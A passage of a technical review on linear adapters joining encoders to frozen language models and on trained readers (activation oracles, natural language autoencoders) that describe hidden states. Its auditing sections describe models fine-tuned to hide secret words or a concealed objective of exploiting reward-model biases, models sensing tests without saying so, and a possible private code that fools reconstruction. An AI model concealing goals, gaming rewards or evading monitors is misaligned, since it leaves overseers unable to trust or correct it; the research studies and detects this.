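| BEIT, further trained to classify images | 196 | 51.0 | – |
| CLIP | 144 | 54.9 | 40.3% |

Training more of the system did not consistently improve results. A MAGMA model with the same CLIP encoder scored 47.5 on captioning and 41.5% on question answering.

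The most informative comparison is between the two trained versions of BEIT, which share a design. Training one of them further to classify images more than doubled its caption score. This extra training taught BEIT to separate the categories that words happen to name. Merullo and colleagues call this the effect of "linguistic supervision", but a classifier receives its classes as numbers and never processes a word.

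A similarity score did not predict these results. Merullo and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each model. GPT-J's states for captions were almost uncorrelated with every encoder's states for the matching images. However, they took GPT-J's states from its last layer, while the encoders were joined to it at its input.

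### Which visual facts get through?

To test what GPT-J could recover, Merullo and colleagues had it caption 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The caption named the right animal for 59% of the photographs with CLIP as the image encoder, 43% with NFRN50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with an untrained NFRN50. The true rates are probably higher, because the scoring program looked up one word at a time. That would explain why it counted no captions of polar bears or Siamese cats as correct with any encoder.

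BEIT's captions usually named the wrong animal, but Merullo and colleagues argue that it tended to be a similar one. Their first measure, closeness in a taxonomy, is weak evidence because BEIT's mistakes averaged 0.80 and animals picked at random averaged 0.76. Their second measure, which is better, scores how well the listed properties of the animals named in the captions, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle, match those of the animal in the picture. BEIT scored 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for random animals and 0.74 for the untrained encoder. For rhinoceroses, which BEIT's captions named only 4% of the time, the score was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for random animals. This measure also counts correct names, so it somewhat overstates how similar the wrong animals were.

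GPT-J could identify the general kind of animal from BEIT's states, but often not the species. Linear probes suggest that most of this loss happens in the encoder. Probes were also worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs from BEIT's states than from the other encoders' states. When a probe could detect an object in an encoder's states, GPT-J generally mentioned it.

The three encoders also learned from different images, so LiMBeR can't separate the effect of language from the effect of data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 10 million images. Linear probes on both did about equally well on ImageNet (65.8% and 66.4%), but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%). When each encoder supplied the visual input to a language model, CLIP led by 7.5 percentage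 points on questions about text inside images, and the two were nearly equal on most other questions.

Encoders can also learn these distinctions without language, though. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained much larger encoders on 2 billion web images without captions. Those with at least 5 billion weights could match or beat CLIP's average score on questions about images. An encoder with 2 billion weights, trained only on images of charts, tables and documents, beat a CLIP of the same size at reading text and charts, 40.4% to 36.1%. These experiments used a nonlinear connector and also trained the language model, so they don't show that a linear map into a frozen model would work as well.

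### How much of a caption comes from the image?

A fluent caption can contain details that the encoder never supplied. Merullo and colleagues call this "LM runoff". If the soft prompt conveys only a beach, GPT-J may add that someone is building a sandcastle, because beaches and sandcastles often occur together in text. If the picture does contain a sandcastle, the soft prompt will seem to have conveyed more of the image than it did.

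In principle, one can separate the two sources word by word. For a caption w₁, w₂, … and a soft prompt I, the information that comes from the image is

Σₜ log₂ [p(wₜ | earlier words, I) / p(wₜ | earlier words)]

Kuratov and colleagues applied this measure to crammed passages. If the image raises the probability of "beach" from 0.01 to 0.5, that word carries 5.6 bits from the image. If "sandcastle" has a probability of 0.02 after "beach" whether or not GPT-J receives the image, it carries no bits from the image, even if the image does show a sandcastle. The soft prompt of a different image would be a fairer baseline than no image, since training also teaches the linear layer to make GPT-J write in the style of a caption.

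The untrained encoders are a rough version of that baseline. Their linear layers were trained on the same captions, yet they scored only about 5, so matching style and common phrases adds very little to the score. For questions, the control is a "blind" GPT-J that gets the text without the image. It answered 37.0% correctly, so CLIP's 40.3% looks like a small improvement. But results differ widely between kinds of question, which the average doesn't show.

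| Question begins | No image | NFRN50, untrained | BEIT | NFRN50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What animal is" | 10.2% | 10.8% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 63.6% |
| "What room is" | 15.0% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 39.3% | 65.9% |
| "What sport is" | 22.0% | 24.9% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 67.6% |
| "What color is the" | 30.5% | 33.1% | 28.9% | 34.0% | 40.3% |
| "How many" | 33.6% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| "Is the" | 64.1% | 64.8% | 58.9% | 64.6% | 61.1% |

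With CLIP, the kind of animal, room or sport clearly came from the image. Colour came through only weakly, and there is no sign that numbers did. On counting and yes-or-no questions, GPT-J did worse with CLIP or BEIT than with no image at all. NFRN50 did not have this effect, possibly because it adds 2 vectors per image while the others add 144 or 196. Merullo and colleagues did not control for this difference. Captioning doesn't require a long prompt, since Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023), in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, joined CLIP to another frozen language model with a single vector per image.

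Even when the information comes from the image, the language model does much of the conversion into words. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment by Schwettmann and colleagues, who also fed a frozen language model through a linear layer. They found that neurons deeper in the model, rather than in its early layers, converted the visual information into text and had a causal effect on the captions. *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024) similarly reports that a projection trained into a frozen language model learns to draw on knowledge the model already has.

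### Speech through one linear layer

A transcript leaves much less room for guessing than a caption, because it has to reproduce the speaker's exact words. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained linear layers to connect two frozen speech encoders, Whisper-Small and Moonshine-Base, to frozen language models, using 960 hours of people reading books aloud. Each adapter normalises the size of the encoder's vectors, multiplies them by one matrix, adds a fixed vector, and normalises the size of the results. It produces one soft-prompt vector for every frame of audio, about 50 a second for Whisper.

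Word error rate, the standard measure, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. When the adapter passed Whisper's states to Gemma-3-4B, the error rate on clear recordings was 2.98%, compared with 4.05% for Whisper's own decoder, the part that normally writes the transcript. Part of that lead comes from the scoring, which counted numerals and abbreviations as errors. The adapter had also trained on the same kind of recording, while Whisper had not. Gemma-3's original training included images, which might have helped it use unfamiliar vectors, but the adapter still reached 3.24% with Gemma-2-2B, which was trained on text alone.

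### Carrying an adapter to a second language model

If one linear map related the input spaces of two language models, an adapter built for the first would work in the second after a single matrix multiplication. Kielian and colleagues call such a map a bridge. They tested several bridges from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 that had the same linear form but were fitted to different vectors.

The simplest way to map between the two models' embeddings is a least-squares fit on 80% of the 163,983 tokens they share. To test this on words, Kielian and colleagues replaced Gemma-3's embeddings for nearly all the shared tokens with ones mapped from Gemma-2 and rescaled to the usual length. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 78.6% to 77.2%. A pure rotation reached just 54.1%, even though it placed 97% of held-out tokens closest to their correct counterparts. As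 with the Universal Activation Bus, finding the right match is much easier than producing a vector the receiver can use.

Kielian and colleagues trained other bridges through a frozen Gemma-3. They trained some to make Gemma-3 copy a text from Gemma-2's mapped embeddings, and others to make it transcribe speech from the vectors of one or both Gemma-2 speech adapters. They then tested each bridge on both speech adapters and as a source of word embeddings.

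| Bridge fitted on | Errors, Whisper adapter | Errors, Moonshine adapter | PIQA with mapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | 264% | 331% | 77% |
| Transcripts of speech | 375% | 394% | 54% |
| General text | 475% | 491% | 59% |
| Whisper adapter's vectors | 3.2% | 75% | 53% |
| Moonshine adapter's vectors | 67% | 4.3% | 52% |
| Both adapters' vectors | 3.1% | 4.3% | 52% |
| Half text, half Whisper vectors | 3.3% | 154% | 58% |

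A bridge worked only on the kind of vector it was fitted on. Across four pairings of language models, Kielian and colleagues tried 113 combinations in which the bridge had never received speech. All 628,167 resulting transcripts had error rates of at least 50%. These failures also serve as a control for the language model's expectations, because they show that Gemma-3 can't produce a passable transcript by guessing.

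Bridges fitted on one encoder's adapter failed completely with the other encoder's adapter in 14 of 16 tests. The two exceptions are the 67% and 75% in the table. Even switching to a second adapter for the same encoder, trained from the same starting weights with a different optimizer, raised the error rate from 4.3% to 6.5% for Moonshine and from 3.2% to 40.5% for Whisper. With Whisper, 286 of the 2,620 transcripts were empty.

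A single linear bridge fitted on both adapters works for both, so the cross-encoder failures came from what the earlier bridges were fitted on, not from the limits of a linear map. The successes are weaker evidence that the two language models' input spaces are similar. As Kielian and colleagues point out, a bridge trained on an adapter's vectors uses the same recordings and objective as a new adapter built directly for Gemma-3. It could therefore succeed even if the two input spaces had nothing in common.

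### Why a map fails outside its region

Training data determine what a linear map does only in the directions that the training vectors span. Suppose every training vector lies in a subspace S, and N is a matrix for which Nx = 0 for every x in S. Then the maps W and W + N fit the data equally well, but they can send a vector outside S to different places. For example, every matrix with rows (1, a) and (0, b) sends (1, 0) and (2, 0) to themselves, but it sends (0, 1) to (a, b), which could be any vector.

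The Moonshine speech adapter's vectors occupy at most 417 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2's input space. This subspace holds only about 40% of the squared length of a typical Whisper vector, so fitting a bridge on Moonshine alone provides little information about how to map the rest of that vector.

Token vectors cover every direction, but unevenly. The 64 directions in which they are strongest account for 28% of their squared length, but only 5 to 7% of the speech vectors'. A more basic problem, familiar from optimised soft prompts, is that training on text does not determine how a model responds to vectors that match no word. Two models could therefore respond identically to every token and still respond differently to the same vector lying between tokens.

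The speech vectors are far from any word. The adapters' outputs had a median cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 with the nearest token, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between held-out tokens and the nearest other token. Gaussian noise did not work as a substitute for real speech vectors in fitting a bridge. When Kielian and colleagues added it to the inputs of a bridge learning from transcripts, the error rate stayed at about 100% or more, even in a case where the noise put the inputs as far from the nearest token as speech vectors are.

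Moving the speech vectors closer to word vectors didn't help either. With Qwen2.5 or Gemma-2 as the receiver, a version of the token-fitted bridge with a different normalisation gave the speech vectors a median cosine of 0.42 to 0.63 with the nearest token. That range overlaps the one for real words, but neither model produced usable transcripts. For bridges into Gemma-3, Kielian and colleagues made a more useful comparison by measuring each vector's cosine with the vector that an adapter built directly for Gemma-3 gives for the same frame of audio. The median was 0.55 to 0.62 for three routes that worked, 0.39 for one that partly worked, and 0.08 and 0.11 for two that failed. They caution that six routes are too few to establish a rule.

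## How are networks trained to describe hidden states in words?

An adapter for images or speech feeds a frozen language model. Researchers use a similar arrangement to describe a language model's own hidden states. The model being described, called the subject model, is the sender. The receiver is either a second run of the subject model or a copy of it, and most designs train the copy.

### Inserting a state and training nothing

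Patchscopes and SelfIE, two similar methods from 2024, need no training. A researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the subject model into a second run and prompts the model to describe it there. The state is inserted as a word embedding or at a later layer. InSPEcT adapts Patchscopes to soft prompts.

This can work because a transformer's layers share one residual stream, so a direction may keep its meaning from one layer to the next. But a mid-layer state is out of distribution at the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, without further training, a copy of a model produced nonsense when it received such states as word embeddings. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues asked models without such training yes-or-no questions about states from seven collections of text. The models' accuracy was close to chance, though the researchers suspect the prompt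 format was partly responsible.

### Training a copy to answer questions

Training a copy requires questions with known answers, and nobody has a full list of what a hidden state contains. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, who named this task LatentQA in 2024, avoided this problem by putting the answers in the subject's system prompt. A system prompt is the set of instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. If it includes an instruction to talk like a pirate, they know the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" They insert states from the conversation into the copy and train it to give that answer.

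An activation oracle is a LatentQA model with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The system prompt |
| Yes-or-no questions from seven datasets | "Is this statement true?" | Existing labels |
| Context prediction | Produce the 12 tokens before these states | The text itself |

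For context prediction, the oracle receives the states of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and predicts 1 to 20 tokens that come before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The three tasks together provided about one million examples. The states came from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the subject, and the later tests used the 50% layer.

The oracle's prompt names the layer, then has one placeholder token for each state, then asks the question. After the oracle's second layer, each placeholder has a state h of its own. If v is the subject's state, the oracle continues from

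h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Suppose h is (0, 2) and v is (30, 40). The length of v is 50, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8), and h′ is (0, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 3.6). If v were (3, 4), h′ would be the same, so the oracle gets no information about the length of v. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's state instead of adding to it, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made the oracle's states grow too large during training.

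This formula is the only link between the two models, and it has no trained parameters. Training changes only the copy, through LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and 90 for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

### What the first oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to versions of the subject models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles had been trained only on states from the original models.

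In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses hidden states. In a second test, a Llama model followed encoded instructions in its prompt. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. This is weaker evidence that the oracle can find unstated facts, because the prompt did contain the instructions, though in code. In a third test, the oracle also beat the earlier tools on models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it.

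The fourth test used models fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' states on the same harmless prompt. Its training had not included this kind of vector. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers could usually name the topic of the bad advice, as could an agent using an existing method that needed tuning for each task. Methods that only question the model matched or beat the oracle in one of the four tests.

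Another experiment tested whether the oracle could report facts that were not in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, gave each model only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three tasks, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low compared with the fine-tuned models' own accuracy of over 80% on such questions, but the states the oracle received may not have contained all the facts.

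Varied training helped the oracles, which did best after training on all three tasks in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. On Qwen3-8B, replacing some of the questions with context prediction examples improved most scores, even when the total number of examples stayed the same. But the oracles weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they answered even when they had little information.

### Better questions and stronger injection

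The first oracles were hard to use because they gave vague answers and invented details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the LatentQA questions used in training. When a question asks for a detail that the hidden state doesn't contain, training on it teaches the oracle to guess.

They made four changes to the training for Qwen3-8B:

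1. *New questions.* Another language model splits a passage of the subject's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states.
2. *The subject's own text.* Context prediction uses reasoning that the subject wrote, where the first oracles used web pages and other people's conversations. What a model writes next depends on its own states, while the next words of a web page depend on someone else.
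3. *More layers.* The oracle receives states from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, around 60% to 70% of the way up.
4. *Stronger injection.* The inserted vector is twice as long, which turns the example above into (0, 2) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 5.2).

Bauer and colleagues built a set of tests called AObench, scored so that guessing gives 0. The original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, and the subject's own text alone raised it to 0.274. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but those in ease of use substantial. The new questions at first led to more detectable fabrications, because a specific claim is easier to disprove than a vague one, but the later changes reduced them.

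Oracles also do better when they read more states. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's state and 2.10 from the last 50 when asked why the subject was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Qwen3-8B scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. For simple yes-or-no facts, though, extra training on particular tasks never made an oracle better than a linear probe.

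### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Someone has to choose the questions for every oracle, and the training questions need known answers. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids both requirements by using the hidden state as the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two networks together. The verbaliser turns a state into a few paragraphs of text, called an explanation, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the state from that text alone.

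The verbaliser is a copy of the subject. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token. The researchers replace that token's word embedding with the subject's state, rescaled to a fixed length much longer than an ordinary word embedding. They suspect that the extra length helps the vector pass through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can use it. In informal trials, applying a learned affine map to the state when inserting it, which is effectively a stitching layer, improved results slightly.

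The reconstructor is a copy of the subject's lower layers, up to the layer that supplied the state. It processes the explanation, and a trained affine map turns the reconstructor's state at the last token into the rebuilt vector. This half of the system is trained by direct matching, with text as the input.

The verbaliser and reconstructor need a warm start before they can train together. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, receives many text snippets, each cut off at a random point, and summarises the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the subject's states at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the states from the summaries. Without this stage, some early runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable English,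 so readability has to come from the warm start and from a penalty during later training for drifting too far from the starting model.

The main training then minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the subject's state, z is an explanation sampled from the verbaliser, and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser can't, because its output is a sequence of separate words and there is no gradient to pass back through the choice of a word. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. Here the reward is higher when the reconstruction error is lower.

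Suppose the verbaliser writes four explanations of one state, and their errors are 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. In the version used for open models, training compares each explanation's error with the errors of the others for the same state, so it makes the first two explanations more likely and the last two less likely.

To report how well the loop works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

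FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean state. Always outputting the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the average error is 0.15 and states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. The warm start alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. As with a similarity score, the unreconstructed part may include small components that strongly affect the subject.

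Explanations with higher scores also tended to be more informative. In five tests where the researchers knew part of what the state should contain, explanations for three Claude models improved during training, sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three models but the best results in four of the five tests, so FVE is better for tracking progress within one training run than for judging which NLA is most useful.

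### One state through the loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the hidden state at the line break. The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit".

1. The researchers rescale the state and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt.
2. The verbaliser writes five short paragraphs. They describe a comic verse about an animal, probably a rabbit, with "habit" as another possible rhyme. They also quote phrases that were never in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".
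3. The reconstructor receives these paragraphs, without the couplet or the original state, and produces a vector.
4. During training, the distance between this vector and the original would determine the verbaliser's reward and the correction to the reconstructor.

The explanation alone is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 had planned its rhyme, because anyone who knew that the line contained "carrot" and "grab it" might guess "rabbit". The researchers therefore edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and called the difference between the two vectors Δ. Then they changed the subject's own state at the line break to

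h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

They also replaced the state completely with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This is closer to a stitching test, since the subject's upper layers have to run on the reconstructor's output at that position. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made the older Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when the NLA came from the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

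An edit that mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the subject was planning. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one state from the system prompt and adjusted that state in the same way as before. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. However, the behaviour itself is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

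### How a learned reader differs from a stitch

| Design | How the state enters the receiver | What trains | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stitch | Through a learned affine map | The map | Right answers, or a match with the receiver's own states |
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | Inserted into another prompt | Nothing | – |
| LatentQA | Replaces a placeholder's state | A copy of the subject | Correct answers to questions |
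| Activation oracle | Rescaled and added to a placeholder's state | A copy of the subject | Correct answers and predicted text |
| NLA | Rescaled, in place of a word embedding | Two copies, one of them cut short | Accurate rebuilding of the state |

Oracles and NLAs lack the safeguard of a frozen receiver, so training the receiver can make up for a bad sender. A correct answer from an oracle shows at most that the fact can be decoded from the state, not that the subject uses it. In this respect, an oracle is a very flexible probe whose questions and answers are in English.

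Errors are harder to notice in a written description than in a classifier's labels. An experimenter can count the wrong labels a classifier gives when it runs on bad states, but a language model can fill gaps with plausible text, as in image captions. Outside a controlled test, there is usually no correct answer to compare that text with.

The link can be so simple because training starts from a copy of the subject. The copy begins with the subject's coordinates, so it needs no map to convert them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Li and others that models explain their own computations better than a different model does. But the copy also starts with everything the subject knows, and may use that knowledge to add details that the hidden state doesn't supply.

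Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two designs by fine-tuning verbalisers to answer questions. These did better than an oracle trained on the questions alone. However, training a copy to reproduce the preceding text was often just as good a preparation for the questions, and it took fewer resources.

### Auditing with natural language autoencoders

In the main test of usefulness, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd behaviors matched known biases.

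Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining hidden states. The NLA helped agents connect a habit with its cause but did not help them find many more habits. When agents could search the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

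The descriptions also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. Those from just below the middle of the network mentioned reward-model biases, while those from two thirds of the way up mentioned particular habits but not the idea behind them.

Both copies in this NLA started from the fine-tuned model, so the verbaliser's weights already held what the subject had learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out that hidden knowledge. Drawing it out helps an auditor wherever the knowledge was stored, but the result is weaker evidence that the particular hidden state contained it.

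NLAs have also suggested causes of real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned the eventual language long before the answer began. In the Russian case, they did so even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples that paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

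Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, 26% on a set of programming problems and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rates depend on the number of tokens sampled, so they are better for comparing situations than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

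### Stated limits and current use

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that explanations often contain false details about the text, and that claims about the subject's reasoning could be wrong in ways that are harder to check. They advise reading for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other methods. An NLA does not show which part of a state led to which sentence, and the verbaliser could draw inferences that the subject never made. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

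Compute is another limit. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each state, which makes it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In May 2026, Anthropic therefore considered NLAs unsuitable for large-scale monitoring during training and used them mainly in audits before release. By December, according to Lindsey, the company was running production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why models attacked real computer systems. The team made this change partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better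 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team does not yet consider the new monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

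## Do these readers report what the state contains or what they would guess?

Suppose we give a learned reader a hidden state and ask where Alice comes from, and it answers "France". The subject model may have represented that fact, or the reader may have recovered the name "Alice Dubois" from the state and guessed France from it, as anyone would. If the reader is an NLA, "France" may even be a signal that only the reconstructor can use.

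### Rebuilding the input text

A reader could recover the input text from a hidden state, which is called text inversion, and then answer questions about the text as well as any other language model. Its answers would reveal nothing about how the subject model had interpreted the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, therefore ask whether readers convey privileged information, which is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

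Their text-only baseline gives a language model the subject's input and the question, but no hidden states. They compared it with a LatentQA reader on simple facts. The subject, reader and baseline were all the same Llama model with 8 billion weights. They also trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its hidden states, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text.

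| Fact | LatentQA reader | Text only | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Country a dish comes from | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company that makes a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 42% |

All three methods averaged 64%. This shows that these questions can't distinguish a reader that works by inversion from one that doesn't, because the subject and the reader know the same facts.

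A better test puts something in the state that the text doesn't contain, such as a secret word that researchers fine-tuned a model to hide. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, point out that the word never appears in the text, so an oracle that only rebuilt the text would answer wrongly. Their four oracles named the word far more often than chance.

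In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a vector for one of 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's states at layer 12 while the model processed unrelated web pages. They then had an NLA describe the states at layer 24. The descriptions mentioned the added concept more and more often over most of the NLA's training. Inversion can't explain this, because the web pages stayed the same.

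NLA training still rewards inversion to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing built a variant that receives states from 12 neighbouring positions, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system, so quoting alone could earn most of the reward.

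### Filling in from the reader's own knowledge

Li and colleagues trained subjects on biographies of invented people that the reader had never processed, to separate the subject's knowledge from the reader's. In one version, the facts fitted what each person's name suggested, and the LatentQA reader gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up facts, it was 0% for all six attributes they tested. When the reader was given states from the subject trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the ones the subject had learned.

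Li and colleagues also taught the reader the made-up facts. Its accuracy averaged 24% over the six attributes when both models had learned the facts and 27% when only the reader had. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for some of both scores. But if the answers had come from the subject's knowledge, accuracy should have fallen to chance when the subject hadn't learned the facts. The simplest explanation is that the reader recovered the person's name from the state and added what it knew about that person.

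This experiment used one training recipe. Activation oracles, whose training is more varied, scored about 14% on a similar set of biographies, even though the oracles had not learned the facts themselves. A reader can therefore recover some of the subject's knowledge from its activations.

A reader may also give an answer that would suit almost any state. Torrielli and colleagues asked each of their oracles 6,000 questions about 20 secret words. Without hidden states, an oracle's input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. With them, the oracles' written answers were right 22% to 43% of the time. Nearly all the wrong answers were either blank or made up of words outside the 20, such as "secret", "password" or "yes".

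The oracles' written answers often left out information they had extracted from the state. When Torrielli and colleagues had them score each of the 20 words as a possible answer, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. Scoring found the right word in a third to a half of the cases where the written answer named none of the 20. Generic words fit many states fairly well, so in free text an oracle can produce one instead of a specific word that the state supports.

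### Useful descriptions with false details

NLAs write several paragraphs about each state, and correct information can sit beside invention. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the two separately. One language model answered questions from the description alone. Another received the original text and checked each claim in the description against it. These are the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released:

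| Subject model | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuation chosen from ten | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, but it offered three different names, all wrong. The last column somewhat overstates the problem, since a true report of something the subject had inferred would also count as unsupported.

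To test whether descriptions convey more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues replaced the right description with that of a closely related text that has a different answer. For example, the answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice for "Alice lent Bob a book" and Bob for "Bob lent Alice a book". In the NLAs they trained, before the main training, the correct answer was about 2 to 3 times as probable with the right description as with the swapped one. A few hundred steps into the main training, it was about 3 to 11 times as probable. The descriptions therefore conveyed details of the particular text. But unsupported claims and badly written passages also increased as reconstruction improved.

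The rate of false claims stayed flat during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had hoped it would fall. Removing a single true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so training should have favoured true claims. But a wrong name can still help the reconstructor because it indicates that the text is about a name.

Some true information also has no effect on the reward. Suppose a state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the average of the other two is still (0, 0), so the best possible expected squared error for a guess of length 1 is 2 with or without the description. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and had it use the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal"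 identifies the state as (1, 0). NLAs trained this way stayed about as useful, and their unsupported claims increased more slowly.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly, using a language model to check the claims. This reward made checkable claims considerably more accurate when they used it for the last 50 training steps, but mostly made the descriptions vaguer when they used it throughout training.

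### Private codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code in which "mirror" stands for a compass. The reconstructor would then produce a good reconstruction from a false description. As with the noise clusters that stitched successfully into image classifiers, the signal needs no natural connection to how the receiving network interprets it.

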